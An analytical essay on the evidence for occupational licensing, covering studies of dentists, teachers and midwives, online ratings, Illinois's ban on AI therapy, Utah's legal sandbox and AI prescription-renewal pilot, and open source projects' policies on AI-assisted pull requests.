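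Recruits are useful to study because they include people who rarely visited a dentist. Their teeth reflect both how well dentists treat patients and how often people can afford to see one, so better treatment and fewer visits could have cancelled each other out. That would be a poor result for the public, but it would not mean that the stricter rules failed to produce better dentists.

Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) studied teachers in New York City, where schools employed certified teachers, uncertified teachers and people who had entered through shorter alternative programmes. Certification works as a licence for public school teachers because the state normally requires it. The researchers measured how much pupils' test scores improved under each teacher. They found little difference between the groups on average, and much larger differences among teachers with the same certification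 status. A school could therefore judge how well someone would teach far better by observing their first years in the classroom than by checking their certification.

Another study of New York City teachers, by Boyd, Lankford and colleagues (2008), has the table's only positive result for teachers. It examined a broader set of qualifications, including teachers' academic records, and found that pupils in poor schools did better as those qualifications improved. The two findings are compatible because qualifications as a whole can predict good teaching even if the certificate alone does not.

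Average quality may hardly change if a licensing rule keeps out the weakest teachers but also deters some of the strongest, who have other careers open to them. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) therefore examined the whole range of quality, measured by the selectivity of the college each teacher had attended. They found that stricter licensing raised the lower end of the range among secondary school teachers, without a significant fall in quality in districts with many poor or minority pupils. This supports the idea that a licence can screen out weak candidates, but a selective college is only an indirect sign of good teaching.

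Smith and colleagues report that Hotz and Xiao (2011) found state child care regulations improved the average quality of care but reduced the number of providers, especially in low-income areas. Better-off families got better care, but some poorer families lost a cheaper option and may have had to rely on something worse than the care the rules removed. A study that measures quality only among the remaining providers will miss any such harm.

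Nurse practitioners have advanced nursing degrees and can diagnose and treat common illnesses, but many states let them work only under a doctor's supervision. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that routine check-ups for children cost less in states where nurse practitioners could provide them without supervision, and that infant mortality was no higher there. Johnson, drawing on this study and others, reports that nurse practitioners' pay rises when states give them more independence, while doctors' pay falls.

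The last result is good evidence of a rent. Before the reform, part of the doctors' income came from a rule that kept competitors from offering check-ups, and the rule brought no health benefit that researchers could detect. However, infant mortality is a crude measure of a check-up's quality, because very few check-ups affect whether an infant survives.

### Why licensing helped in some cases and not in others

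The midwife laws set a standard where there had often been none. The studies of dentists and nurse practitioners compared stricter and looser rules for people who already had years of training. At least two of the three accounting studies in the table likewise examined raising an existing requirement to 150 hours of college credit. Leland's model predicts this pattern, since a modest standard may help customers while a profession left to itself raises the standard too far. Most null results are therefore evidence against making a licence stricter, and weaker evidence on whether to have one at all.

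The seriousness of the possible harm also matters. A bad midwife could kill a mother, and a woman in labour could not judge whether the midwife knew how to prevent an infection. Customers have less need of a licence for interior designers, because they can judge a designer's past work themselves, and a bad choice only wastes some money on furniture, a mistake they can learn from.

A licence can add less where other safeguards exist. Nurse practitioners had already qualified as nurses, and patients could sue them for malpractice. Schools can watch a new teacher at work and decline to keep a poor one. A midwife in 1910, by contrast, often worked alone in the patient's home.

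A licensing examination also needs to test something that makes the work better. California required building contractors to pass a written examination, but Maurizi (1980) found that it had changed little in 11 years, and half of it not at all. Applicants could pass by studying earlier tests instead of learning to build. American medical students once had to take an examination in clinical skills, which cost each of them $2,000 plus travel to one of five cities. More than 90 per cent passed, and medical educators thought it measured the skills badly. The examiners abolished it in 2021.

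Doctors are a difficult case for this explanation. Their mistakes can be fatal and patients cannot easily judge their competence, yet one of the two studies in the table found mixed results and the other found no effect. One of them, by Law and Kim (2005), covers the period when licensing first emerged. Perhaps medical schools then taught too little that helped patients, so requiring a degree kept out few bad doctors. Midwives, by contrast, could learn a few simple precautions that saved lives. There are too few studies to test this. There are also too few to tell which differences between midwives and other occupations mattered most, because the midwife laws had nearly all the favourable conditions at once.

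An open source project that tests and reviews every change is more like the clinic than the home birth, because it already has ways to catch bad work. Restricting who may contribute can still save such a project review time, but it has more scope to improve software where a hidden flaw could seriously harm users and maintainers have no reliable way to find it.

### Whether poor measures explain the null results

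Defenders of licensing can object that researchers measure quality badly, and Johnson agrees that the measures are imperfect. These measures include how quickly accountants are promoted, malpractice insurance premiums and online reviews. A weakness in a building may not appear for decades, if ever.

Random errors in a measure of quality make an estimate less certain but do not bias it towards zero. The more serious problem is a measure that misses the kind of quality a licence improves. For instance, an accountant's promotion may depend on winning clients, while the licence is meant to protect investors who rely on the accounts. Finding no effect on promotions is therefore weak evidence that the licence does not improve quality. The dental study is stronger evidence, since healthy teeth are what patients want from a dentist.

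Even a good measure of quality may fail to show a law's effect if bad outcomes are rare. Suppose a law cuts deaths in childbirth by 7.5 per cent, and researchers compare a million births under the law with a million without it. If 70 mothers in 10,000 would otherwise die, the expected numbers of deaths are 6,475 with the law and 7,000 without it. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 120, so a gap of 525 is easy to detect. If only 2 mothers in 10,000 would otherwise die, which is much closer to the modern American rate, the expected numbers are 185 and 200. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 20, which is larger than the expected gap of 15, so the study would probably miss the effect of an equally effective law. This is one reason to trust the early midwife result more than modern findings of no effect on deaths.

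Researchers may also measure quality too soon after a law changes. Suppose 4 per cent of an occupation's members leave each year and newcomers who have met a new training requirement replace them. After ten years, only about a third of the members have had the training. If it makes their work 6 per cent better, average quality has risen by 2 per cent. Johnson notes that changes affecting only new entrants can take a decade or longer to have their full effect on pay and employment, and effects on quality should be at least as slow.

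Kleiner and Soltas offer a way around the problem, because customers' spending can reflect aspects of quality that no researcher measured. By their estimate, customers value licensed work enough to offset most of its higher price, even in occupations that many states do not license. This seems to conflict with the studies that find no improvement. Either licences improve work in ways that the studies miss, or customers wrongly assume that a licensed worker is better. Johnson points out that this belief would make people willing to pay more even if the licence did nothing for quality, so spending alone cannot show which explanation is right.

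The objection is therefore partly right. Null results based on indirect measures of quality, such as promotions, should count for little, but those based on patients' health are harder to dismiss. Even by the more generous measure of quality, licensing leaves customers slightly worse off on average. Pay is also much easier to measure than quality, so economists will find the costs of licensing more reliably than its benefits, and the published evidence probably makes licensing look worse than it is.

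### Exemptions for people already in the occupation

When a state introduces a licence or makes one stricter, it usually exempts existing practitioners from the new requirement, which Americans call "grandfathering". If customers need protection from anyone without 1,500 hours of training, they need it just as much from a practitioner who has worked for years without that training. Exempt practitioners get the higher pay that comes with less competition, while newcomers pay for the training.

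On Kleiner and Soltas's estimates, an exempt worker gains the full 15 per cent rise in pay, while a newcomer has to train for it and the rise covers only 60 per cent of the cost of training. This explains why practitioners often campaign for licences that would make the average worker worse off.

Exempting everyone who was working on a certain date is hard to justify on grounds of quality. A long record of good work can justify an exemption, as it can for open source insiders, and a 60-year-old has little time left to recover the cost of a course. But the exemption would be more convincing if the state at least asked existing practitioners to pass the examination, which costs them much less than the training and would show who lacked the necessary knowledge.

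The history of licensing laws shows that concern for the public and self-interest both played a part. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, collected the dates of laws covering more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States were more likely to license complex work and work in which mistakes have serious consequences for customers, and they usually licensed it earlier, as we would expect if they wanted to protect the public.

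Competition also made licensing more likely. This is hard to test directly because immigrants may choose places where a trade is already thriving. Carollo and colleagues therefore predicted how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state. European immigrants tended to settle where people from their country already lived, and people from different countries tended to do different kinds of work. If many bakers came from one country, for example, new migrants from there would increase competition for bakers in states where their compatriots had settled, regardless of local demand for bread. Occupations that faced more such competition were more likely to become licensed. Immigration could also have raised genuine fears about quality, but the result is consistent with practitioners using licences to keep competitors out.

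Whether an occupation was organised also mattered, as Stigler had argued. Across nine large occupations, the chance that a state would regulate an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after a professional association formed there. Some associations may have formed because a law was already likely, which would overstate their influence. States eventually replaced more than half of the milder rules, such as certification, with licensing, and seldom repealed licensing requirements.

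Professions often still influence who may compete with them once a licence exists. In North Carolina, the board of dental examiners acted against people who whitened teeth without a dental licence. The dentists may have believed that whitening was dangerous, but they also stood to gain these competitors' customers. The US Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015 and limited the power of licensing boards run by active members of the profession.

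Incumbents sometimes support relaxing the rules. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, encouraged abolishing the clinical skills examination. Johnson thinks this was probably because the number of places at medical school limits the supply of new doctors more than the licensing requirements do. According to figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, quoted by Conversable Economist, first-year places for the standard medical degree increased by 34 per cent between 1980 and 2025, while the population grew by 50 per cent and the number of people over 64 by 140 per cent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. Some of those applicants would not have made good doctors, but a limit on places would turn people away even if every applicant were suitable. Patients may benefit from the training that a medical licence requires but still pay more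 because too few people can get that training.

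## Evidence from ratings, certificates and regulated trials of AI services

Licensing keeps people out of an occupation before they have done any work in it. Less restrictive ways to protect customers include publishing other customers' ratings, certifying providers, which Friedman preferred to licensing, and admitting new providers on trial while a regulator counts what goes wrong. If any of these works about as well as licensing, exclusion is harder to justify.

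### Licence badges and star ratings

Websites where householders hire painters and plumbers often show licences and ratings side by side, which lets researchers see which one customers use. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests on one such American platform in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*. A customer describes a job and several professionals send quotes. The customer sees each professional's price, average star rating, number of reviews and, if the platform has verified a licence, a badge.

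Professionals uploaded proof of their licence, and the platform usually took about six days to check it before showing the badge. The length of the delay was close to random, so quotes sent just before and just after the badge appeared should otherwise be similar. Customers were not detectably more likely to hire a professional once the badge was visible. The chance of a hire rose by 2.8 percentage points after a professional's first review, which was typically five stars. This was a large change, since only 7 per cent of quotes on the site led to a recorded hire.

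The badge comparison could have missed an effect of about one percentage point. But even by the largest estimate of its effect on hiring, the badge was worth less to customers than a $5 discount on a $200 job.

Customers may ignore the badge because they trust the law to have kept unqualified people out already. In a survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements, fewer than 1 per cent gave licensing as one of their top three reasons for choosing that person. Yet 53 per cent supported licensing laws and only 16 per cent opposed them. Customers also gave the badge more weight when they had quotes from both licensed and unlicensed professionals, which is when a certificate would help them choose. The study is therefore good evidence that a badge adds little to reviews in a market that the law already regulates, but weaker evidence about what customers would do without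 the law.

To study the laws themselves, Farronato and colleagues scored each state's requirements for each occupation, including fees, examinations and years of experience. Oregon's requirements for pest controllers, who must be 18, pay $206 and pass two examinations, are close to the average. Rhode Island's requirements for plumbers, who must be 22, pay $737, pass two examinations and have five years' experience, are one standard deviation stricter. Where requirements were one standard deviation stricter, customers received 2.2 per cent fewer quotes per request, quoted prices were 3.9 per cent higher and final prices were 3.2 per cent higher. Customers were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the platform again. Five-star reviews followed 48 per cent of hires, and the estimate rules out an increase of much more than one percentage point.

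Ratings could still fail to reflect a small improvement in the work, since customers who pay more may expect more. The comparison also left out states that don't license the occupation, so, like the dental studies, it tests stricter licences against looser ones. A study by the Institute for Justice of six occupations, including barbers and locksmiths, also found no gain in ratings from licensing or from stricter licences. Its only statistically significant result was that customers rated cosmetologists higher in New York than in Connecticut and New Jersey, which have more burdensome licences.

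Ratings favour people who already have some. A skilled newcomer with no reviews loses work to an average professional with ten, much as a programmer with no merged changes may struggle to get a maintainer's attention. Farronato and colleagues found hints that the badge helped professionals whom nobody on the site had yet hired, though the estimate was imprecise. In the published version, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) add some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. A certificate may therefore be most useful to people who have not yet had a chance to build a reputation.

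### Requests that nobody accepts

Ratings come only from customers who hired someone. Blair and Fisher (2022), in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, studied the earlier stage, when customers are still looking and some find nobody. They used 21 million customer requests on HomeAdvisor, a platform that sells these requests to professionals as leads.

After New Jersey began requiring a licence for pool contractors in 2019, the share of pool requests that at least one contractor accepted fell by 10.2 percentage points, or 16 per cent, compared with other states. Blair and Fisher also compared neighbouring counties across state borders where only one state licensed a task. The share of requests accepted was 13.9 points, or 25 per cent, lower on the licensed side. Customers made as many requests as before, so the fall came from a shortage of professionals.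 The fall appeared in all but the most densely populated counties.

Some of that shortage is specific to the platform, which admits only people who meet the state's requirements. A contractor without the new licence disappeared from the site at once but may have kept working for old customers. Fisher also worked for Angi, which owns HomeAdvisor and earns money from each lead it sells.

Blair and Fisher found that licensing did not lead customers to search more, and they conclude that it brought customers no benefit. That inference is weak because a person looking for a pool contractor does not yet know whether anyone will accept the job or how well they will do it, and in most cases the data end before any work begins. The study is strong evidence that licences make help harder to find, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the help is better.

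We can learn little about medicine or law from either study. A homeowner can see peeling paint and warn other customers, but a patient whose doctor has missed an early cancer may still leave a five-star review. Home services can have hidden faults too, such as bad wiring behind a wall. Farronato and colleagues point out that their measures probably miss hidden dangers, harm to people other than the customer, and rare but serious mistakes. Stanford News' *The value of occupational licensing dims in the online world* adds that the findings do not necessarily apply to health care workers.

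### Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people

Clients may also find it hard to judge the quality of psychotherapy. The Illinois General Assembly responded to AI with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025 and forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, detect clients' emotions or make treatment decisions. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

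A service's legality under the Act does not depend on how well it performs. Offering a chatbot as therapy would be illegal even if it had relieved depression as well as a therapist did in a clinical trial, although the size of the fine depends partly on the harm. The ban applies even if a licensed therapist supervises the chatbot and accepts full responsibility for it, so accountability cannot explain the whole rule. The Act also has no procedure for testing services and approving those that prove safe.

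The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. These exemptions limit any rent, because people who cannot afford a therapist can still use these alternatives. They also make the Act's protection depend partly on what a provider calls the service.

The Act's purpose clause covers only protecting people seeking therapy. However, Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement of the Act's aims that also includes "protecting the jobs" of the state's mental health providers. Southern Illinois Now reports that the legislative director of the Illinois social workers' association called the law a win for both public protection and "professional integrity".

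Conversable Economist describes such alliances with the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that supported limits on alcohol, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because the limits raised their profits. A social worker could support the Act for both kinds of reason. Both chambers passed it unanimously, which suggests that worry about chatbots extended well beyond the people whose jobs the Act protects. The association's praise shows that it wanted the law, but not how much its lobbying mattered.

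### Marks of human origin

A label can support human work without forbidding other work. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" certification in 2025. To use the Guild's trademarked seal, an author signs an agreement and declares that a person wrote the book's text, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. The Guild relies mainly on the author's word, but if the declaration is false, it can withdraw permission to use the seal and enforce its trademark.

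Such a mark describes how a book was written, not how good it is. A clumsy novel can earn it, while an excellent history does not qualify if its author let a model draft two chapters. The mark rests on a declaration, whereas even the lax sealers at Wildberg had the cloth in front of them when they attached the seal. It is also a poor signal in Spence's sense, because a false declaration takes no more effort than a true one, and only honesty or the fear of exposure prevents false claims.

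Some readers value human authorship for its own sake, and an honest label helps them whether or not the book is good. The rents from the label are probably small while authors without it can sell in the same shops. Those rents would grow if publishers or booksellers began to require the label, because authors could then be shut out over how their books were written.

### Utah's trial of new legal services

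In the United States, rules against the unauthorised practice of law reserve most legal services for lawyers. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved companies could have non-lawyer owners or use non-lawyers to provide services. The companies had to report what they did, and customers could complain to the regulator. By January 2024 the trial had received 105 applications and had 51 authorised providers.

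*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports 14 complaints among the 76,216 services provided, or about one for every 5,400. Nine concerned one of the three harms the regulator counts: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise legal rights, or the purchase of a service the customer did not need. Three audits found no substantial harm and rated the work at least satisfactory.

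These numbers are encouraging, but people who receive bad legal advice often do not know it. Those who do know have little reason to report it, since the regulator does not help to resolve individual complaints, according to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form*. If only one harmed customer in 100 complained, nine complaints would mean 900 harmed customers, or 1.2 per cent of services. End-of-life planning was also the largest category of work in 15 of the first 18 months with data, and a mistake in a will may not be discovered until after the client dies.

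A count of complaints against ordinary lawyers would have the same problems, but Cornett and colleagues note that nobody systematically collects comparable data on them. Without such data, the trial cannot show whether its customers did better or worse than people who hired a traditional law firm.

The trial also did not test AI working alone. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement delivered about four fifths of the services, and a lawyer had some involvement in the rest. Only one company in the most innovative category was authorised, and it withdrew without serving anybody. The low number of complaints is therefore mainly evidence about lawyers working in new kinds of business.

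Leaders of the trial told Cornett and colleagues that resistance from parts of the legal profession had influenced how they regulated it. In 2023 the court narrowed the trial to services aimed at people who lack legal help, and the regulator temporarily stopped taking applications. A customer feedback form from the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation now lists seven participants. The narrower criteria are a more likely reason for the smaller number than complaints, which were few. Supervision also took a lot of time. The regulator depended on volunteers, and some of its leaders thought it had spent too much effort on providers who posed little risk.

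### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created a similar programme for AI in 2024. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that agrees to conditions. These may include compensation for users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. One early agreement covered ElizaChat's mental health app, which schools can offer to teenagers. Utah chose to supervise this AI mental health service, whereas Illinois later banned AI from providing therapy.

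The best-documented agreement concerns Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The company brought the proposal to Utah, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The AI questions the patient and can renew an existing prescription for up to 90 days. It covers about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances and injections, and passes difficult cases to a doctor.

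The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the trial's three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews every renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. The company moves to the next phase only if the state is satisfied that the previous one was safe.

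Fierce Healthcare reported results for the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal for 72, and the first doctor to review them agreed with about 66 of these recommendations. It declined to renew the other 28 and referred them to a doctor. Doctors judged about 19 of these referrals correct and nine too cautious. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

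The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has since started an independent evaluation. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. But the American College of Physicians argues that agreement alone does not show that the AI is safe to use independently. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they could agree with a wrong answer.

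A record without serious incidents is also weak evidence of safety until the number of renewals is large. If the AI's true rate of serious harm were one in 170 renewals, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of making 500 renewals without causing any.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that each renewal requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day, pointing out that doctors were still approving every renewal.

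The board's general claim, that renewals are a task for licensed practitioners, is about who does the work, and doctors stand to lose business if AI takes over renewals. But members of the medical and pharmacy boards also raised concerns about how well the system would handle particular drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) responded to several of these concerns by proposing to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to require questions about bleeding before the AI renews a blood thinner. The state later reported that it had removed one drug and changed the process for others. Incumbents can evidently identify dangers even when they have business to lose, which is a good reason to consult them without giving them a veto.

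Doctronic has a commercial interest too. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it too cautious. That may be a sensible correction, but a company that hopes to expand has a reason to correct excess caution more eagerly than excess confidence. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state had added pilots with three more companies and two Utah health systems had signed on.

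### Liability and harm that appears late

The professions' best reply is that a licence identifies a person who owes the patient a duty of care and who can be sued or lose the right to practise. In Doctronic's terms of service, Utah's officials found a clause saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, which might not have covered the ambulance for a patient hospitalised by a bad prescription renewal.

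The state could address this without reserving the work for doctors. Its officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit on damages for renewals, and the state has since reported changing the terms to clarify liability. Like the strict-liability credential for AI output, this approach works only if the company can pay, and it helps only patients who discover that a renewal harmed them.

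Many patients harmed by a renewal may never find out. The licensing board warned that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request is sometimes a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. If no one notices, the patient has no reason to complain at the time and may be grateful for the convenience. The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months, which is too short to reveal much slow harm.

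However, licensed professionals do not always provide the reassessment the board describes. According to the policy memorandum, a doctor covering for a colleague often approves renewals from a queue after a limited look at the patient's recent results, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. Some patients would otherwise go without their medicine, which is also dangerous. The memorandum concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and because missing information matters most in long-term illness.

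To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow similar patients who renewed the same drugs either through the AI or through ordinary clinics, and compare how many in each group became seriously ill. Until such evidence exists, the professions' reply is a strong argument against moving to the third phase, when most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor reviewing them. It is a much weaker argument against the first phase, in which a licensed doctor must still approve each renewal.

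## What open source policies and pull request records show

The main figures on Doctronic's AI came from doctors who worked for the company. Open source is easier for outsiders to study because projects publish their rules, and GitHub keeps most of their pull requests along with the maintainers' replies. Researchers can see how many projects restrict AI-assisted work, how much work people submit and what reasons maintainers give for refusing it.

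### Rules on AI in 281 projects

In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) looked for rules about AI in the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found them in 245. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including Linux and Zig, and classified all 281 policies by hand. Of these, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 per cent forbid it.

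Policies that permit AI use usually set conditions. Two thirds of the policies (67.3 per cent) require a high level of human involvement, which typically means contributors must understand, check and be able to explain what they submit. Almost half (48.8 per cent) require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43.4 per cent hold them responsible for the result. Maintainers are stricter about AI-written comments and discussion than about code. Such text is acceptable under 13.9 per cent of the policies and forbidden under 27.8 per cent.

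These percentages cover only projects that have written a policy, and about seven in eight of the popular repositories apparently have not. Even if all 42 projects with bans were among the 2,000 repositories, they would make up only 2 per cent of them. But a search of policy files misses rules that projects state elsewhere or never write down. A maintainer can also use a GitHub setting to limit pull requests to collaborators without mentioning it in any file.

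*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of the 1,000 most popular repositories, found 118 policies, of which 78 per cent permitted AI. The later study covers many more projects, so its higher figure does not show that projects relaxed their rules. Revisions to existing policies are better evidence. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of them new in 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. Of the 31 changes that came with a clear explanation, eight improved quality controls and three restricted AI use further. By contrast, NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents.

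Hora and colleagues also counted the countermeasures that maintainers say they will take against AI slop. They found 188, and one policy can contain several.

| Countermeasure | Number | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | The work |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | The person's past work |
| Refuse autonomous agents | 26 | The tool |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | The person |
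| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | The work |
| Write instructions for agents | 4 | The tool |
| Label the pull request | 4 | The work |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | The person |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | The person |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | The person's past work |

Of the 188 countermeasures, 133 involve closing pull requests, banning users or denouncing them, all in response to something a person has already submitted. Only 15 restrict people before anyone has seen their work, by turning away newcomers, capping pull requests or accepting none from outside. These early restrictions are the most open to suspicion of protecting rents, and they are rare in written policies. Bans also keep people out, but a careful newcomer is unlikely to be banned unless maintainers misjudge the work.

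Open source practitioners seem to have similar preferences. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* includes a survey of 229 of them, in which 73 per cent said they were likely to adopt stricter automated tests and 71 per cent would close submissions with obvious warning signs without reading them. Only 39 per cent were likely to require proof of identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. If insiders mainly wanted to keep newcomers out, endorsement should have been more popular. However, the respondents included ordinary contributors, and some maintainers may have rejected the requirement only because checking identities or endorsements takes a lot of work.

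### The reasons projects give

Robles and German studied the policies of 209 projects to find out why maintainers adopt them. Their counts do not show how widespread each view is, because they sought a wide range of views and took about half of the projects from a hand-picked list on which bans are common.

Of 42 projects that prohibit AI, 34 mention the burden on reviewers and 33 mention code quality. Twenty-four mention copyright, since a model may reproduce code that the project has no right to use. Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the legal right to submit their code, and 15 of the 42 raise accountability because they doubt that anyone can honestly certify this for a model's output. Fourteen say that AI prevents newcomers from learning, and eight object on ethical grounds, such as models' energy use.

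The 34 projects that allow AI under conditions give some of the same reasons. All mention quality and insist that contributors understand what they send, 30 mention reviewers' time, and 12 mention learning. Projects that permit AI without conditions do not explain why.

Robles and German also judged the main reason for each project's ban. They chose quality and the work of maintaining poor code for 18 projects, legal uncertainty for 16 and ethics for eight. Better models would directly weaken only the first reason. If most of the bans remain after AI-written code improves, that will not be good evidence that maintainers are protecting rents, because 24 of the 42 bans are mainly about legal uncertainty or ethics.

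These stated reasons, like the promises of quality in guild charters, cannot rule out rents. How the rules treat insiders is more informative. Seventeen of the 209 projects explicitly distinguish newcomers from regular contributors. Five of them, including Ghostty, exempt trusted maintainers, who may use AI as they see fit. These exemptions, like those from licensing, may reflect either self-interest or the maintainers' good record.

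Six projects reserve easy tasks for newcomers. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, forbids using AI on these tasks because they are meant for learning. Such a rule is hard to explain as a way to keep outsiders out, since the maintainers could do the tasks faster themselves.

### How many more pull requests arrived

Complaints about volume are easier to check than motives. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* examines 294 popular projects from a directory of projects that offer tasks to newcomers. They received about 1.2 million pull requests between 2023 and 2025, excluding those from accounts marked as bots. The researchers treated 2025 as the year when AI-assisted contributions became routine. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to project 2025 as if nothing had changed, and compared the projection with the actual figures.

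| Contributors | Extra pull requests a week | Change in volume | Change in merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| All | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |

The projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than projected, or 27,000 over the year. Nearly all the extra ones came from recurring contributors, meaning anyone who sent a project more than one pull request or issue, including maintainers and paid staff. Kibana, a data-analysis program made by the company Elastic, received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. If the number had grown by 20 per cent in 2025, as it did in 2024, Kibana would have received about 437 a week. It received about 108 more than that, which is equivalent to a fifth of the extra pull requests across all 294 projects.

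The merge rate for one-time contributors fell much more than their numbers rose. It was 18.18 per cent below the projected level, at about 40 per cent of their pull requests instead of about half. On the study's figures, the projects were projected to receive roughly 420 one-time pull requests a week and merge 210. They actually received about 445 and merged about 180. This left about 55 more unmerged each week than projected, or less than one more a month for the average project.

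A few projects may have fared much worse than the average, and even one bad submission can take hours to review. But these figures do not show a large influx of newcomers in 2025. They fit better with existing contributors, including insiders, using AI to produce more.

The method's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The licensing studies could compare states that changed their laws with states that did not, but AI tools reached all 294 projects at about the same time. The method therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's growth. The researchers tested the model by pretending that the change had come in January 2024. The test showed no false effect on pull requests, but it did show one on issues, the reports in which people describe bugs or request features. The finding that issues ran 8 per cent below the projection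 in 2025 is therefore less reliable.

The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The overall merge rate fell by 1.1 per cent, less than it fell for either recurring or one-time contributors, which should not happen when the mix of contributors barely changes, as it did here. The researchers projected each series separately, so the results did not have to be consistent with each other. Some of the rise in one-time contributors may also be due to how they were defined, since a person who first contributed in December 2025 had almost no time to contribute again before the data ended.

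Even an exact merge rate would not show whether contributions got worse. Suppose half of newcomers' pull requests deserved merging in both 2024 and 2025. If maintainers started closing any pull request whose description sounded like AI, the merge rate would fall even though the work was as good as before. The smaller fall for recurring contributors does not show that newcomers' work got worse, because reviewers may have become harsher only towards newcomers. A better test would have reviewers judge a mix of pull requests from both years without knowing who wrote each one or when.

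*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 84.8 per cent of AI-assisted pull requests from developers who had no code of their own in the project, compared with about 73 per cent of those from developers who did. Among pull requests written without AI, developers who already had code in the project had the higher merge rate. These results are a reason to doubt that strangers who use AI mostly send bad work. But researchers can detect AI use only when it leaves traces, such as a disclosure or an agent's signature. Contributors who hide their use of AI may also take less care, and a study like this would count their work as human.

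### What maintainers label as slop

The figures from the 294 projects end in December 2025. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) continues to July 2026 and covers only pull requests that maintainers openly called slop. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or label. Removing false matches left 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 people. The monthly number was five or fewer for most of the period before September 2025, reached 342 in May 2026, and stayed near that level in June and July.

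The pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 repositories, and about 42 per cent came from two projects. Transformers, a machine learning library, had 454, and Click, a library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 repositories had fewer than five each.

The figure of 76 is a lower bound on the number of affected projects. The search misses projects whose maintainers close bad pull requests without renaming or labelling them, complain only in the comments, or block outsiders altogether. Some pull requests also disappear from GitHub, as seven did during the study. Hora and colleagues found 91 policies that threaten to close slop with little or no review, in a sample about a fifth as large. Some of those maintainers may never have had to carry out the threat, but the comparison suggests that the search missed many affected projects.

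For the same reason, the rise over time may partly reflect wider use of the word "slop". It became a popular insult during this period, and a maintainer who would have called a pull request "spam" in 2024 might have called a similar one "AI slop" in 2026. The figure of 1,786 is also not a minimum count of bad AI-generated work, since maintainers can misjudge both the quality and the origin of what they label.

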